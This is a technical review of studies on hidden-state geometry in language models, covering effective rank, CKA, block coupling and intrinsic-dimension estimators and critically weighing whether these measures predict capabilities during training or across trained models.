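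The link between CKA and cooperation also held after adjustments for model family, tokenizer and size, so CKA reflects more than an obvious shared origin. The link was strongest in the first third of the layers, far from the output. Potter and colleagues suggest that CKA may be a proxy for properties that are hard to measure directly, such as overlap in training data.

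## Effective rank during training

Researchers can compute a geometric measure at many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to test whether it changes along with the model's abilities or before them. Much of this work uses effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the hidden states vary substantially. In language models, effective rank falls, rises and falls again while the loss declines almost steadily. Some of these changes coincide with changes in what the model can do, but the evidence that effective rank can predict a new skill before it appears is much weaker.

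### Effective rank and spectral decay

Effective rank starts from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, expressed as shares of the variance p₁, p₂ and so on. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The expression in brackets is the entropy of the shares, and researchers often call the resulting effective rank RankMe. Four equal shares of 0.25 have an entropy of ln 4, so the effective rank is 4. If one direction has all the variance, the effective rank is 1. With shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17 and the effective rank is about 1.2, even though the states vary along four directions.

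Some papers put singular values into the same formula. The singular values of the centred table of hidden states are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, and taking square roots makes the shares more even. In the example, the square roots are about 0.98, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the shares become 0.77, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08, and the effective rank is about 2.2. This is almost double the value calculated from the eigenvalues of the same hidden states, so readers can't directly compare values from papers that use different versions.

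A related measure describes how quickly the eigenvalues shrink. In language models they roughly follow a power law:

i-th eigenvalue ∝ i^(−α)

The tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first if the decay exponent α is 1, and a hundredth if α is 2. Over 1,000 directions, an α of 1 gives an effective rank of about 180, and an α of 2 gives about 5. Over 4,000 directions, an α of 1 gives about 425, so the exponent is easier to compare between models of different widths.

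### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues, who removed the top principal components in the SciQ test, tracked both measures in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. They took the last token's last-layer state from each of 15,000 web texts and computed effective rank from the eigenvalues of the states' covariance matrix. Using only the last token excludes the first, whose very long state vector could push the effective rank towards 1.

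| Phase | Effective rank | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Falls rapidly | Repetitive text that ignores the context |
| Expansion | Rises two- to threefold | Predictions come to match short word sequences in the training data |
| Compression | Falls | Accuracy on trivia questions rises sharply |

The first phase coincides with the start of training, when updates are still getting larger. The pattern also appeared in the intermediate layers and on other datasets, and it did not depend on the number or length of the texts. In OLMo-2 7B, the expansion and compression repeated late in training.

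Li and colleagues measured how closely a language model follows short word sequences by comparing it with an "∞-gram" model. For each next token, the ∞-gram model finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data, and counts what followed it there. They computed the Spearman correlation between the probabilities that the two models gave to the answers to factual questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The matching stretch was four tokens or shorter in 72 per cent of cases, so the correlation mostly reflects short-range statistics.

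In Pythia models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, this correlation rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. TriviaQA accuracy rose suddenly at about the time the correlation levelled off, and most of the gain came during the compression. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short-range statistics during the expansion and learn to use longer contexts during the compression. But TriviaQA questions also require particular facts, which the model may have seen only a few times, so the late gain could come from learning rare facts rather than from using longer contexts.

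Accuracy on SciQ, the set of science questions, improved through both phases. Across checkpoints, it correlated negatively with effective rank, between −0.64 and −0.89 in the five larger Pythia models and −0.62 in OLMo-2 1B. These correlations are weaker evidence of a link than their size suggests, because accuracy rises over training and so will correlate with anything else that trends over the same checkpoints, including the step number. Effective rank also rises and then falls, so a model can have the same effective rank in both phases despite very different abilities.

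Two studies from 2026 found similar phases but suggest that the details vary. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) measured how much information the hidden states carry about the input and output, and found expansion followed by compression. Its 1-billion-parameter model expanded but never came close to the theoretical optimum for compression, whereas Li and colleagues saw effective rank fall in models of that size. These results are compatible because hidden states can concentrate along fewer directions without losing information about the input.

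*Logic Before Language* (2026) trained some models on formal logical derivations before ordinary text. In the middle and later stages of language training, these models had a much lower effective rank and a steeper decay than the others. Effective rank therefore depends on what a model learned earlier as well as on how far it is through language training.

### A toy model of expansion and compression

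Li and colleagues also built a model simple enough to analyse mathematically, to find out why effective rank would rise and then fall. The model multiplies an input x by a matrix θ to get a feature vector, which represents the final hidden state, then multiplies that vector by a matrix W to get the logits. Its classes represent vocabulary tokens, some more common than others. Training minimises the usual language-model loss by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

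Under the simplifying assumptions of the analysis, each singular value σᵢ of the features changes at the rate

dσᵢ/dt = gᵢσᵢ

where gᵢ depends on how well the current prediction errors line up with that direction. Directions that are already large therefore tend to grow by larger amounts. This alone would not lower the effective rank. If singular values of 3 and 1 both double, they become 6 and 2, and their shares are the same as before. The larger one must also grow at a faster relative rate, so gᵢ must differ between directions.

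In the simulation, the features for common classes separated first. The feature space then expanded and effective rank rose as the predictions for those classes became more confident. Finally, the rare classes began to separate. The features had fewer dimensions than there were classes, so the rare classes had to share directions already in use. From about step 200, the largest direction grew fastest and effective rank fell.

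The researchers then changed one condition at a time:

- With equally common classes, effective rank rose after the warm-up and never fell.
- With three feature dimensions for four classes, it also never fell. Three dimensions are enough here because adding the same amount to all four logits doesn't change the probabilities.
- With squared error as the loss, effective rank rose and soon levelled off.

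In the toy model, compression requires both unequal class frequencies and a bottleneck, meaning too few dimensions for the number of classes. Real language models meet both conditions, since a few tokens are very common and the vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions. But the toy model has no attention or layers, and the analysis assumes that learning one example does not affect the features of another.

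The toy model also weakens the link between compression and long contexts, because it compresses without having any context. During the compression it learns to recognise rare classes, which would fit the view that the gain on TriviaQA comes from rare facts. The toy model isn't enough to confirm that view, but it shows that effective rank can fall without any improvement in the use of context.

### Training after pretraining

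Li and colleagues tracked effective rank through three stages of the further training that turned Llama 3.1 into Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter chat model. Effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, and during direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of responses to favour the preferred one. It then fell steadily during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model earns a reward when its answer passes an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known solution to a maths problem.

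The researchers tested the effect of the third stage on AMC-23, a set of competition maths problems. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. They sampled 512 answers per problem and, if c of them were correct, computed

pass@k = 1 − C(512 − c, k) / C(512, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model did better than before at pass@16 but worse at pass@256. An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen.

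| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@16 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2% | 2% | 28% | 99% |
| After | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The model becomes reliable on problem A but loses its small chance of solving problem B. The gain on A matters more with 16 attempts, but the loss on B outweighs it with 256.

Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search more widely for solutions. But in this experiment, reinforcement learning changed both effective rank and the range of answers, so one change may not have caused the other. A stronger test would keep effective rank high during the same training and check whether pass@256 still fell. A simple baseline would be the number of different answers among the samples, which measures their variety directly.

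Li and colleagues' evidence on supervised fine-tuning has a similar weakness. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-2 1B on one set of chat replies. Later checkpoints predicted new replies from the same set better, but did not improve on replies from a second set and sometimes got slightly worse. When a language model compared the fine-tuned checkpoints' answers with those of versions fine-tuned on the second set, the checkpoints' win rate fell from 14 to 9 per cent with longer pretraining. Effective rank rose over the same checkpoints, but longer pretraining could explain both the rise and the changes in performance. They call their findings "primarily correlational".

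A fall in effective rank can also accompany forgetting. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) found this when they trained Qwen3-0.6B to forecast time series (*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*). They turned each number in a series into a token and compared a pretrained copy of the model with one that had random initial weights. They computed effective rank from covariance eigenvalues, left out the first token, and averaged over all 28 layers.

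| Starting weights | Input | Effective rank | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Time series | About 440 to 10 in 500 steps | Improves |
| Pretrained | Time series | About 50 to 27 | Improves |
| Pretrained | Text | About 165 to 25 | Worsens |

On text, effective rank fell by 85 per cent as the model lost its ability to predict language. The direction of change alone therefore can't show whether a model is getting better or worse.

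The averages also hide that effective rank on time series rose in the pretrained copy's middle layers and fell in its early and late ones. The pretrained copy learned to forecast faster than the other without a rapid collapse, so the collapse may result from starting with random weights rather than being a necessary step in learning a task.

### Whether the collapse predicts a new skill

The collapse at the start of training is central to the claim that effective rank gives advance warning. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained six transformers of 405,000 to 151 million parameters on eight tasks at once, each with three levels of difficulty. Multiplication, for example, ranged from one-digit numbers to pairs of two-digit numbers. Billa counted a task as learned once accuracy reached 50 per cent and stayed there for three checkpoints in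 a row.

These are the steps at which the smallest and largest models learned six of the tasks, at medium difficulty:

| Task | 405K parameters | 151M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a sequence | 700 | 400 |
| Compare two numbers | 400 | 100 |
| Sort numbers | 1,100 | 500 |
| Add | 5,700 | 2,600 |
| Find a remainder | 6,500 | 3,500 |
| Multiply | 6,900 | 3,400 |

For each task, Billa recorded last-layer hidden states on 200 examples and computed effective rank from their singular values. Effective rank dropped to a minimum and then recovered. At all six model sizes, the minimum came before the model learned the hard tasks (addition, remainders and multiplication). The order was the same with three random seeds, in all 54 cases. The models learned the easy tasks during the drop, so no gap was visible between the drop and learning.

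The timing made this result almost inevitable. Effective rank reached its minimum within about the first 1,000 steps for every task, and the models learned the hard tasks at medium difficulty between steps 2,600 and 6,900. A signal set to occur at step 1,000 of every run would also have been right in all 54 cases. Billa also classed tasks as easy or hard by when the models learned them, so the hard tasks were, by definition, ones learned after the early collapse.

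A hard task could have counted against the claim only if a model had learned it very early. This happened at the lowest difficulty, where the 85-million-parameter model learned one-digit multiplication by step 500 and the 25-million-parameter model learned it by step 900. When Billa combined all three levels of difficulty, the success rate at each of those two sizes was 89 per cent (eight of nine cases). One-digit multiplication is probably the exception at both sizes.

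Billa concludes that effective rank shows whether a model will learn a skill, but not the order in which it learns skills. Testing the first claim requires skills that models fail to learn, but the small models learned 142 of the 144 combinations of task, difficulty and model size, and Billa stopped training early in one of the other two. Always predicting success would therefore have been right almost every time. Consistent with the second claim, the depth of the minimum did not predict the order in which a model learned the hard tasks.

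Billa tested Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters and found no gap between the collapse in effective rank and the learning of a skill on easy test sets, one of which consists of 26 simple syllogisms. After screening seven more benchmarks, Billa chose a harder logical deduction task, on which Pythia-2.8B showed a gap of about 49,000 training steps. But effective rank had reached its minimum near the start of training, so the size of the gap mostly reflects how late the model learned the task. Pythia-410M went through the same collapse but never kept the skill, so the collapse would have been a false early sign of learning in that model.

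The definition of the behaviour also affects whether effective rank changes first. Accuracy on a multi-digit answer stays near zero until the model gets every digit right, while the log probability of the correct answer can improve much earlier. Billa repeated the test with thresholds on the log probability, in the five models with up to 85 million parameters. When the threshold was a quarter of the way from the initial to the final value, the minimum in effective rank never came first. When the threshold was halfway, the minimum came first in every case in the smallest model but in only 22 per cent of cases in the 85-million-parameter model.

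Billa argues that these thresholds don't mark a real skill, since accuracy at that point is usually below 15 per cent. That is a good reason not to say the model can already multiply, but its output was already changing before effective rank reached its minimum. The log probability of the correct answers is an obvious baseline for anyone who knows those answers and wants an early warning.

A fairer test would compare runs in which a model learns the same task at different times. The learning time for a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps across Billa's three seeds. If effective rank is a useful precursor, its early trajectory should predict better than the log probability does which run will learn the task first.

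### What the hidden states contain before the skill appears

Billa also trained probes to predict the correct next token from the last layer. Before the model had learned a task, the probes were more accurate than the model's own answers. The probes can do better even though the model also uses a linear readout of the last layer, because Billa fitted each probe to a single task, while the model's one unembedding matrix has to work for all eight.

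Part of the gap arises because Billa scored the probe on single tokens but the model on whole answers. A model that gives each correct digit a probability of 80 per cent gets a four-digit answer right only about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴), so a probe that is right on 80 per cent of digits would appear more accurate than the model even if the two were equally accurate on each digit.

Untrained networks provide another check. An earlier version of the study, with five model sizes, gives the accuracy of probes on random weights and the change by the last checkpoint before each task was learned. On comparisons of two numbers, probes were 95 to 98 per cent accurate before any training. The results for the hard tasks are more mixed:

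| Task | 405K: untrained | 405K: gain | 85M: untrained | 85M: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 47% | 18 points | 54% | 11 points |
| Find a remainder | 63% | 6 points | 66% | 0 points |
| Multiply | 39% | 20 points | 52% | 9 points |

For addition and multiplication, training made the answer easier for the probe to read before the model could produce it. For remainders in the larger model, the probe did no better than it did with random weights. At least for the first two tasks, this gain is better evidence of early learning than the collapse, because it is specific to the right answers. It doesn't show that the change in effective rank caused the gain.

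How low effective rank falls seems to depend on the task. For remainders, it fell to about 2 in models whose sizes differed by a factor of 370. Billa points out that two dimensions are enough here, because remainders can lie on a circle like the hours on a clock. But the models reached this minimum thousands of steps before they could solve medium-difficulty problems, so a value of 2 does not show that they had already formed the circle.

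Because the collapse was deepest in the layers nearest the output, Billa also tested the effect of freezing one layer of the smallest model, which has two layers, for the first 1,000 steps. With one seed, freezing the output layer made the model learn the hardest addition problems 14,000 steps later, while freezing the input layer made it learn them 8,000 steps earlier. With another seed, freezing either layer delayed learning addition. Billa does not treat the experiment as reliable causal evidence.

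Studies have found that structures specific to one skill form at the same time as the behaviour. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in text of fixed width, which requires counting characters. The hidden states came to lie along a curve ordered by character count just as the predictions became accurate. Singh (2026) trained small transformers on comparisons between neighbours in a hidden ranking, such as A < B and B < C, and tested them on more distant pairs, such as A and C. The vectors for the items collapsed onto a one-dimensional curve in ranked order as the models began to get the distant pairs right. This collapse has an obvious use, unlike the general collapse in Billa's models, because a model can compare any two items by their positions along the curve.

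## Whether geometry predicts which trained models perform better

Testing whether a measure tracks one model's performance through training is different from testing whether it ranks separately trained models. Checkpoints from a single run share their size, architecture and training data, and differ mainly in how long the model has trained. Separately trained models can differ in all of these and in many smaller settings, any of which can affect both geometry and performance. A measure can therefore correlate with performance across models without improving on predictions based on their size and training recipe alone.

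Model size alone can produce such a correlation. Kulkarni and colleagues report the following for three small models of the same basic design. The effective rank of the unembedding matrix is given as a percentage of the maximum possible rank.

| Parameters | Effective rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 49% | 6.68 |
| 28 million | 74% | 4.97 |
| 75 million | 85% | 4.62 |

The larger of these three models have a higher effective rank, but larger models usually have a lower loss anyway, so this comparison can't show whether a high effective rank makes a model better. With other changes, effective rank and loss did not always change together. Using a single matrix both to look up tokens and as the unembedding raised effective rank at all three sizes, but the loss got slightly worse in the two smaller models and slightly better in the largest. Training the 28-million-parameter model on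 a different collection of web text left its effective rank at 75 per cent but gave a loss of 6.64, probably because the test text was closer to the original training data.

### 108 models with different training recipes

To separate these influences, Kulkarni and colleagues trained 18 models at each of six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters. The models follow the design of OLMo, an open family of language models, and have hidden states of 64 to 768 coordinates. From a base recipe with 8 billion training tokens, the researchers varied one group of settings at a time:

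- the batch size, which is the number of texts per update, from 32 to 512
- weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training
- the learning rate, which sets the size of each update
- how far the learning rate falls by the end of training
- the number of training tokens, up to 128 billion

The base recipe appears in every group, so there may be only about 14 distinct recipes per size. Runs with more tokens also used larger batches, so the effects of token count and batch size are hard to separate.

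The study's main results concern the unembedding matrix, a fixed table of weights. Hidden states also depend on the input text. The study covers their effect on performance in an appendix, for the final layer only.

Models with a higher effective rank generally had a lower loss on text like their training data. But models with nearly the same loss could have very different effective ranks. At 28 million parameters, models with a loss near 5 had effective ranks from 40 to 80 per cent, and at 4 million, those with a loss around 6.5 had effective ranks from 10 to 80 per cent. The worst models had trained with high learning rates that stayed relatively high to the end, and they did not have the lowest effective ranks.

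Models' loss on unfamiliar text, such as computer code, had a nearly linear relationship with their loss on familiar text. Effective rank had no such consistent relationship with loss on unfamiliar text.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on Python code and on web pages about mathematics. Neither effective rank nor the original loss reliably predicted how well a model learned the new material. Effective rank was also of little use for predicting forgetting, since the fine-tuned models ended up with similar losses on the original kind of text. Models trained with weak weight decay, whose unembeddings had collapsed the most, tended to do best on that text even after fine-tuning.

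Effective rank was a better predictor of loss after quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Among the 4-million-parameter models, those with a lower effective rank almost always had a higher loss after quantisation. Some models with an extremely low effective rank performed well before quantisation but much worse after it. The relation was weaker at 28 million parameters and inconsistent at 75 million. The small models that quantisation harmed most had been trained with weak weight decay, which may also affect how much rounding the weights harms a model in ways unrelated to effective rank.

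### Settings that affect both rank and loss

The experiments with individual settings show why effective rank is an unreliable guide to loss.

| Change in training | Effective rank of the unembedding | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Rises in the smallest models; can fall in larger ones |
| Higher learning rate | Changes little | Depends on model size |
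| Higher final learning rate | Rises | Rises |
| More tokens, with larger batches | Rises | Falls |

Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that small batches lower effective rank because common words appear in almost every batch and repeatedly push the rows of the unembedding in similar directions, while rare words push them only occasionally and inconsistently. A larger batch reduces this imbalance by averaging over more text. Beyond a certain batch size, though, the loss rises again.

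The correlation between effective rank and performance therefore depends on how the training recipes in a sample differ. It will be positive if the models differ mainly in the number of training tokens, and negative if they differ mainly in the final learning rate. A sample of public models mixes many such differences, and their developers rarely vary one setting at a time.

### Late degradation in small models

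Pythia models with up to 160 million parameters get worse towards the end of training. Earlier studies attributed this to the low effective rank of the unembedding. To test that explanation, Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter OLMo model to match Pythia-14M in everything except the order of steps within a layer. Pythia's attention and feed-forward steps take the same input, whereas OLMo's feed-forward step takes the hidden state after attention has changed it.

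| Model | Effective rank | Loss late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | Drops sharply | Gets worse |
| OLMo-14M, same training | Does not collapse | Does not get worse |
| OLMo-14M, 8 billion tokens, batches of 32 | Falls gradually to a low value | Does not get worse |

The third model shows that a low effective rank is not enough to make the loss rise. But it trained on only 8 billion tokens, compared with about 300 billion for Pythia, so it had less opportunity to degrade. The only model that degraded also collapsed, so this comparison can't establish whether a model can degrade in this way without collapsing. A sudden drop in effective rank might also matter more than a low value. The researchers suspect that Pythia's parallel steps contribute to the problem, but they did not establish the cause.

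### Results after adjusting for size and training

The appendix contains regressions for the unembedding and for the final-layer hidden states of each text's last token. These are the results for loss on familiar text. A negative correlation means that models with a higher effective rank had a lower (better) loss.

| Analysis | Unembedding | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation, no adjustment | −0.70 | 0.77 |
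| Adjusted for model size and tokens | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted for all training settings | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Change in R² on held-out models | −0.003 | 0.009 |

Better models had a higher effective rank in the unembedding and a lower one in the hidden states, and both correlations were strong before adjustment. A linear adjustment for size and tokens removed the hidden-state correlation completely and most of the unembedding correlation. Adding either measure to a prediction based on size, compute and tokens made almost no difference on models held out from the fitting.

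The researchers expressed the unembedding's effective rank as a percentage. If they did the same for hidden states, that could partly explain the positive correlation there. With the same power-law decay (an exponent of 1), effective rank is about 18 per cent of 1,000 directions but 11 per cent of 4,000, so wider models get lower percentages. Wider models also tend to have more parameters and a lower loss.

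The researchers also adjusted for size and tokens with a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from both. This left correlations of −0.72 and 0.73, which they took as evidence that the geometry captures something the formula does not. But these values are almost the same as the unadjusted ones, so the fitted formula probably left much of the effect of size in the data.

Adjusting for every training setting is a strict test that could hide a real mechanism. If small batches harmed a model by lowering its effective rank, adjusting for batch size would remove that effect too. But effective rank can't fully explain how batch size affects loss, because the rank keeps rising with batch size after the loss has started to get worse.

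The unembedding's effective rank also correlated with loss among models of the same size, at between −0.61 and −0.71 before adjustment, so differences in size don't fully explain the result. After adjustment for the other settings, the correlation was close to zero at 4 and 8 million parameters, about −0.25 at 16 to 40 million, and −0.48 at 75 million. Only the last was statistically significant, and if the six tests were independent, at least one would be significant by chance about a quarter of the time. The relation may still strengthen with size. Kulkarni and colleagues think the smaller models were more often trained with batches that were too large for them, which kept effective rank high but made the loss worse.

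The best result for hidden states came from fine-tuning. Adding their effective rank to the baseline raised R² by 0.071 for loss on Python code and by 0.030 for loss on mathematical text, but added almost nothing for forgetting. On mathematical text, effective rank had a correlation of 0.91 with loss before adjusting for the training settings and −0.31 after. Higher effective rank therefore went with somewhat lower loss among models with similar training settings, although it went with higher loss across all the models.

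### Limiting the number of directions

These regressions can't show what would happen if a researcher changed rank directly. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) provides a partial test by training models with a limit, D, on their effective hidden dimension. After 5 billion tokens, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose with D:

| D | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 32 | 40.1% |
| 128 | 46.6% |
| 512 | 47.8% |
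| 2,048 | 49.0% |

Most of the gain came from relaxing the tightest limits. Raising D from 32 to 128 added 6.5 percentage points, while raising it further to 2,048 added only 2.4. The effect varied by benchmark. Accuracy on SciQ rose from 50 to 74 per cent, but accuracy on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, was highest at a D of 128.

This result is stronger evidence of an effect than a correlation between trained models, because the researchers themselves limited how many directions a model could use. But effective rank measures how evenly a trained model uses the directions it has, so two models with the same limit can have very different effective ranks. The result shows that too few directions can harm a model, but not that raising the effective rank of an ordinary model would improve it.

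### Benchmark scores of larger models

Studies of larger public models report stronger links with performance, but they have less control over how the models differ. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* compares eight instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, five of them from the Qwen family. The researchers ran each model on the first 20 to 150 tokens of 100 texts. From the last layer, they computed effective rank and the participation ratio, another count of directions:

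participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here λ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Four equal eigenvalues give a participation ratio of 4. If their shares of the total are instead 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the participation ratio is about 1.06 and the effective rank is about 1.2. The participation ratio is therefore even more sensitive to a single dominant direction. The researchers divided each measure by its largest possible value and kept the maximum across text lengths. They also recorded the lowest average entropy of the next-token predictions.

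These three measures all correlated negatively with scores on each of three benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The nine correlations ranged from about −0.75 to −0.32, so models with more concentrated hidden states tended to score higher. With only eight models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.71 in either direction to be statistically significant. Only the correlation between entropy and reasoning scores met that threshold, and entropy describes the model's output rather than its geometry.

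These correlations point in the same direction as the unadjusted hidden-state result from the 108 small models, where a lower effective rank also went with better performance. In that study, the relation to loss disappeared after adjustment for size and tokens. The profiling study did not adjust its nine benchmark correlations in this way. Its one adjusted example is the correlation between entropy and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, which weakened from −0.80 to −0.29 after controlling for model size.

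They also designed a task in which models continue patterns such as DYDYDY, expecting it to depend on compact hidden states. Scores correlated at −0.71 with effective rank and −0.79 with the participation ratio. However, the scoring ignores symbol order, so a model that writes YDD instead of DYD gets full marks. On an existing bracket-matching task, the rank correlation with effective rank was −0.69, which was not quite significant. These results are a reason to test more models, but eight models are too few to separate the effect of geometry from the effects of size and model family.

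A larger sample comes from Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, who studied more than 30 public models. They asked whether different layers respond most strongly to the same directions. For each layer, they computed a Jacobian matrix J, which gives the change in what the layer adds to a hidden state when its input changes slightly. The top singular vectors of J are the input direction to which the layer responds most strongly and the output direction of that response. With one pair of vectors, the coupling between two layers is

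coupling = 1 − |uᵀJv − s| / s

Here J and its largest singular value s come from one layer, while u and v are the top output and input directions of the other. If the layers share both directions, uᵀJv equals s and the coupling is 1. If the directions are unrelated, both uᵀJv and the coupling are usually near zero. The main comparison used many pairs of vectors (a tenth of the hidden dimension) and averaged over all pairs of layers.

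Average coupling accounted for 80 per cent of the variance in scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. It correlated more strongly with these scores than parameter count, number of layers or width did separately. But Aubry and colleagues did not test whether coupling improves predictions of the scores once all three are known, or adjust for the amount of training data.

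Training data could explain much of the result. Pythia-6.9B and Gemma 7B are similar in size, but Pythia-6.9B scored 39 after training on 0.3 trillion tokens, while Gemma 7B scored 64 after training on 6 trillion. Coupling also rose steadily during the training of Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, so longer training may increase both coupling and benchmark scores. A fairer baseline would combine model size with the number of training tokens.

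Coupling also accounted for 93 per cent of the variance in accuracy among checkpoints of three small image models. Because coupling and accuracy both rise during training, this is mainly evidence about how models change over time. Three models are too few to show that coupling can rank finished models by accuracy.

### Layers of one model

Geometry can also help compare the layers of a single model. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) used the hidden states of each layer as text embeddings on 32 tasks, such as classifying reviews and grouping similar articles. It tested several kinds of network, including Pythia and Llama 3 models. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer did better than the last layer, with average gains of 2 to 16 percentage points.

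They then compared task scores with several measures across the layers of Pythia-410M. These included the entropy of the spectrum of a text's token states (essentially the logarithm of their effective rank), curvature, and the stability of the states when the text contained typing errors. All the measures were strongly associated with the scores, and layers with lower entropy and curvature tended to score higher.

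Pythia-410M has only 24 layers, and adjacent layers differ little. Scores often peak near the middle of the network, where entropy also dips, so a layer's distance from the middle could be a good predictor by itself. A geometric measure would need to beat that baseline. The best measures also varied between networks. Curvature was among the strongest in Pythia, while in BERT the strongest were the entropy across different texts and one of the stability measures.

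A pattern that holds across layers may not hold across models. Skean and colleagues also compared Qwen 2.5 with a version trained further on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, and found higher entropy in the mathematical version. Choosing the model with lower entropy would mean choosing the version without this training. The embedding tasks also measure how useful the hidden states are to another program, not how well the model answers questions.

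### How far the results conflict

Most of these findings are compatible because the studies compare different things. Aubry and colleagues' sample includes GPT-2 models with as few as 117 million parameters and Llama 3 70B. Over such a range, almost any quantity that changes with size or training will correlate with benchmark scores. Kulkarni and colleagues found equally strong correlations before adjusting for size and training, and weak ones afterwards. Skean and colleagues compare layers within the same model, so their results concern which layer to use rather than which model.

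The evidence against effective rank is also limited to small models. The 108 models have at most 75 million parameters, and the adjusted correlation among models of the same size was strongest at the largest size. The study did not measure coupling, which might still be informative among models with similar recipes. It also did not measure the middle layers, where entropy and curvature changed most in the Pythia models.

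A better test would be to train many models of the same size, with at least a billion parameters each, while varying batch size, weight decay and the amount of data. Researchers could then use some of the models to fit a predictor of benchmark scores from loss on held-out text, and check whether adding a geometric measure improves its predictions for the other models. Loss is a demanding baseline because it needs no labelled answers and can be computed in the same pass over the text as the hidden states.

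## Intrinsic dimension across layers

Effective rank counts linear directions, so it can be high even when hidden states vary in only a few ways. For example, two coordinates locate any point on a rolled-up sheet of paper, but the roll spreads along three directions, and PCA needs all three. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed locally, which is two for the sheet.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose each hidden state depends on a single number t, which runs from 0 to 2π:

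state = (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t)

The states lie on a curve, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. But the 100 coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the effective rank is 100. The helix of average states that marks position in GPT-2 is a milder case, a single curve that spreads over at least six principal components.

The opposite can also happen. When one direction dominates the variance, effective rank is close to 1, but intrinsic dimension can still be high.

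### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

The TwoNN estimator comes from Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point, it uses only the distance r₁ to the nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to the second nearest. It assumes that points are spread evenly around each point, at least as far as its second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. In d dimensions, a ball's volume grows with the d-th power of its radius, so the chance that the nearest neighbour lies closer than r₂/m is 1/mᵈ. In other words,

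P(r₂/r₁ > m) = m^(−d)

The logarithm of the ratio therefore has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/d, which gives

d = 1 / mean of ln(r₂/r₁)

If the logarithm of the ratio between the distances to a point's second and first nearest neighbours has a mean of 0.5, the estimated dimension is 2, and a mean of 0.1 gives 10. In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume is near its surface, so the two neighbours tend to be at almost the same distance. The density of the points doesn't affect the ratio, because packing them more tightly shrinks both distances by the same factor.

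Facco and colleagues fitted a straight line to the distribution of the ratios instead of taking the mean, and dropped the largest tenth because a few isolated points can distort the result. With 2,500 points, they estimated a dimension of 2.01 for a rolled sheet and 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube.

Each point contributes only one ratio, so the first token's massive activation, which can dominate PCA, has little effect on the estimate. Outlier dimensions can still affect it. If one coordinate varies far more than the rest, a small sample of states lies nearly along a line, and the estimate moves towards 1.

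### Scale, sample size and GRIDE

An estimate of intrinsic dimension depends on the distance between neighbouring points, much as a sheet of paper looks two-dimensional from afar but has visible thickness up close. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points on a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 directions. With samples of about 1,000 points, TwoNN correctly estimated the dimension as 2. With larger samples, the neighbours were close enough for the noise to affect the distances between them, and the estimate rose.

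Using fewer points widens the neighbourhoods but makes the estimate less certain. *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) introduces GRIDE, which keeps all the points and compares more distant neighbours, usually the k-th and the 2k-th. A ball reaching the 2k-th neighbour has roughly twice the volume of one reaching the k-th, so the ratio of their radii is about 2^(1/d), where d is the intrinsic dimension. In 10 dimensions, the 2k-th neighbour is only about 7 per cent further away. GRIDE estimates d by fitting the exact distribution of these ratios, and with k = 1 it uses the same ratio as TwoNN.

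Denti and colleagues tested both estimators on 5,000 points along a noisy spiral, whose true dimension is 1:

| Neighbours compared | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd (TwoNN) | 2.99 |
| 2nd and 4th | 3.01 |
| 100th and 200th | 2.70 |
| 250th and 500th | 1.56 |
| 750th and 1,500th | 1.00 |

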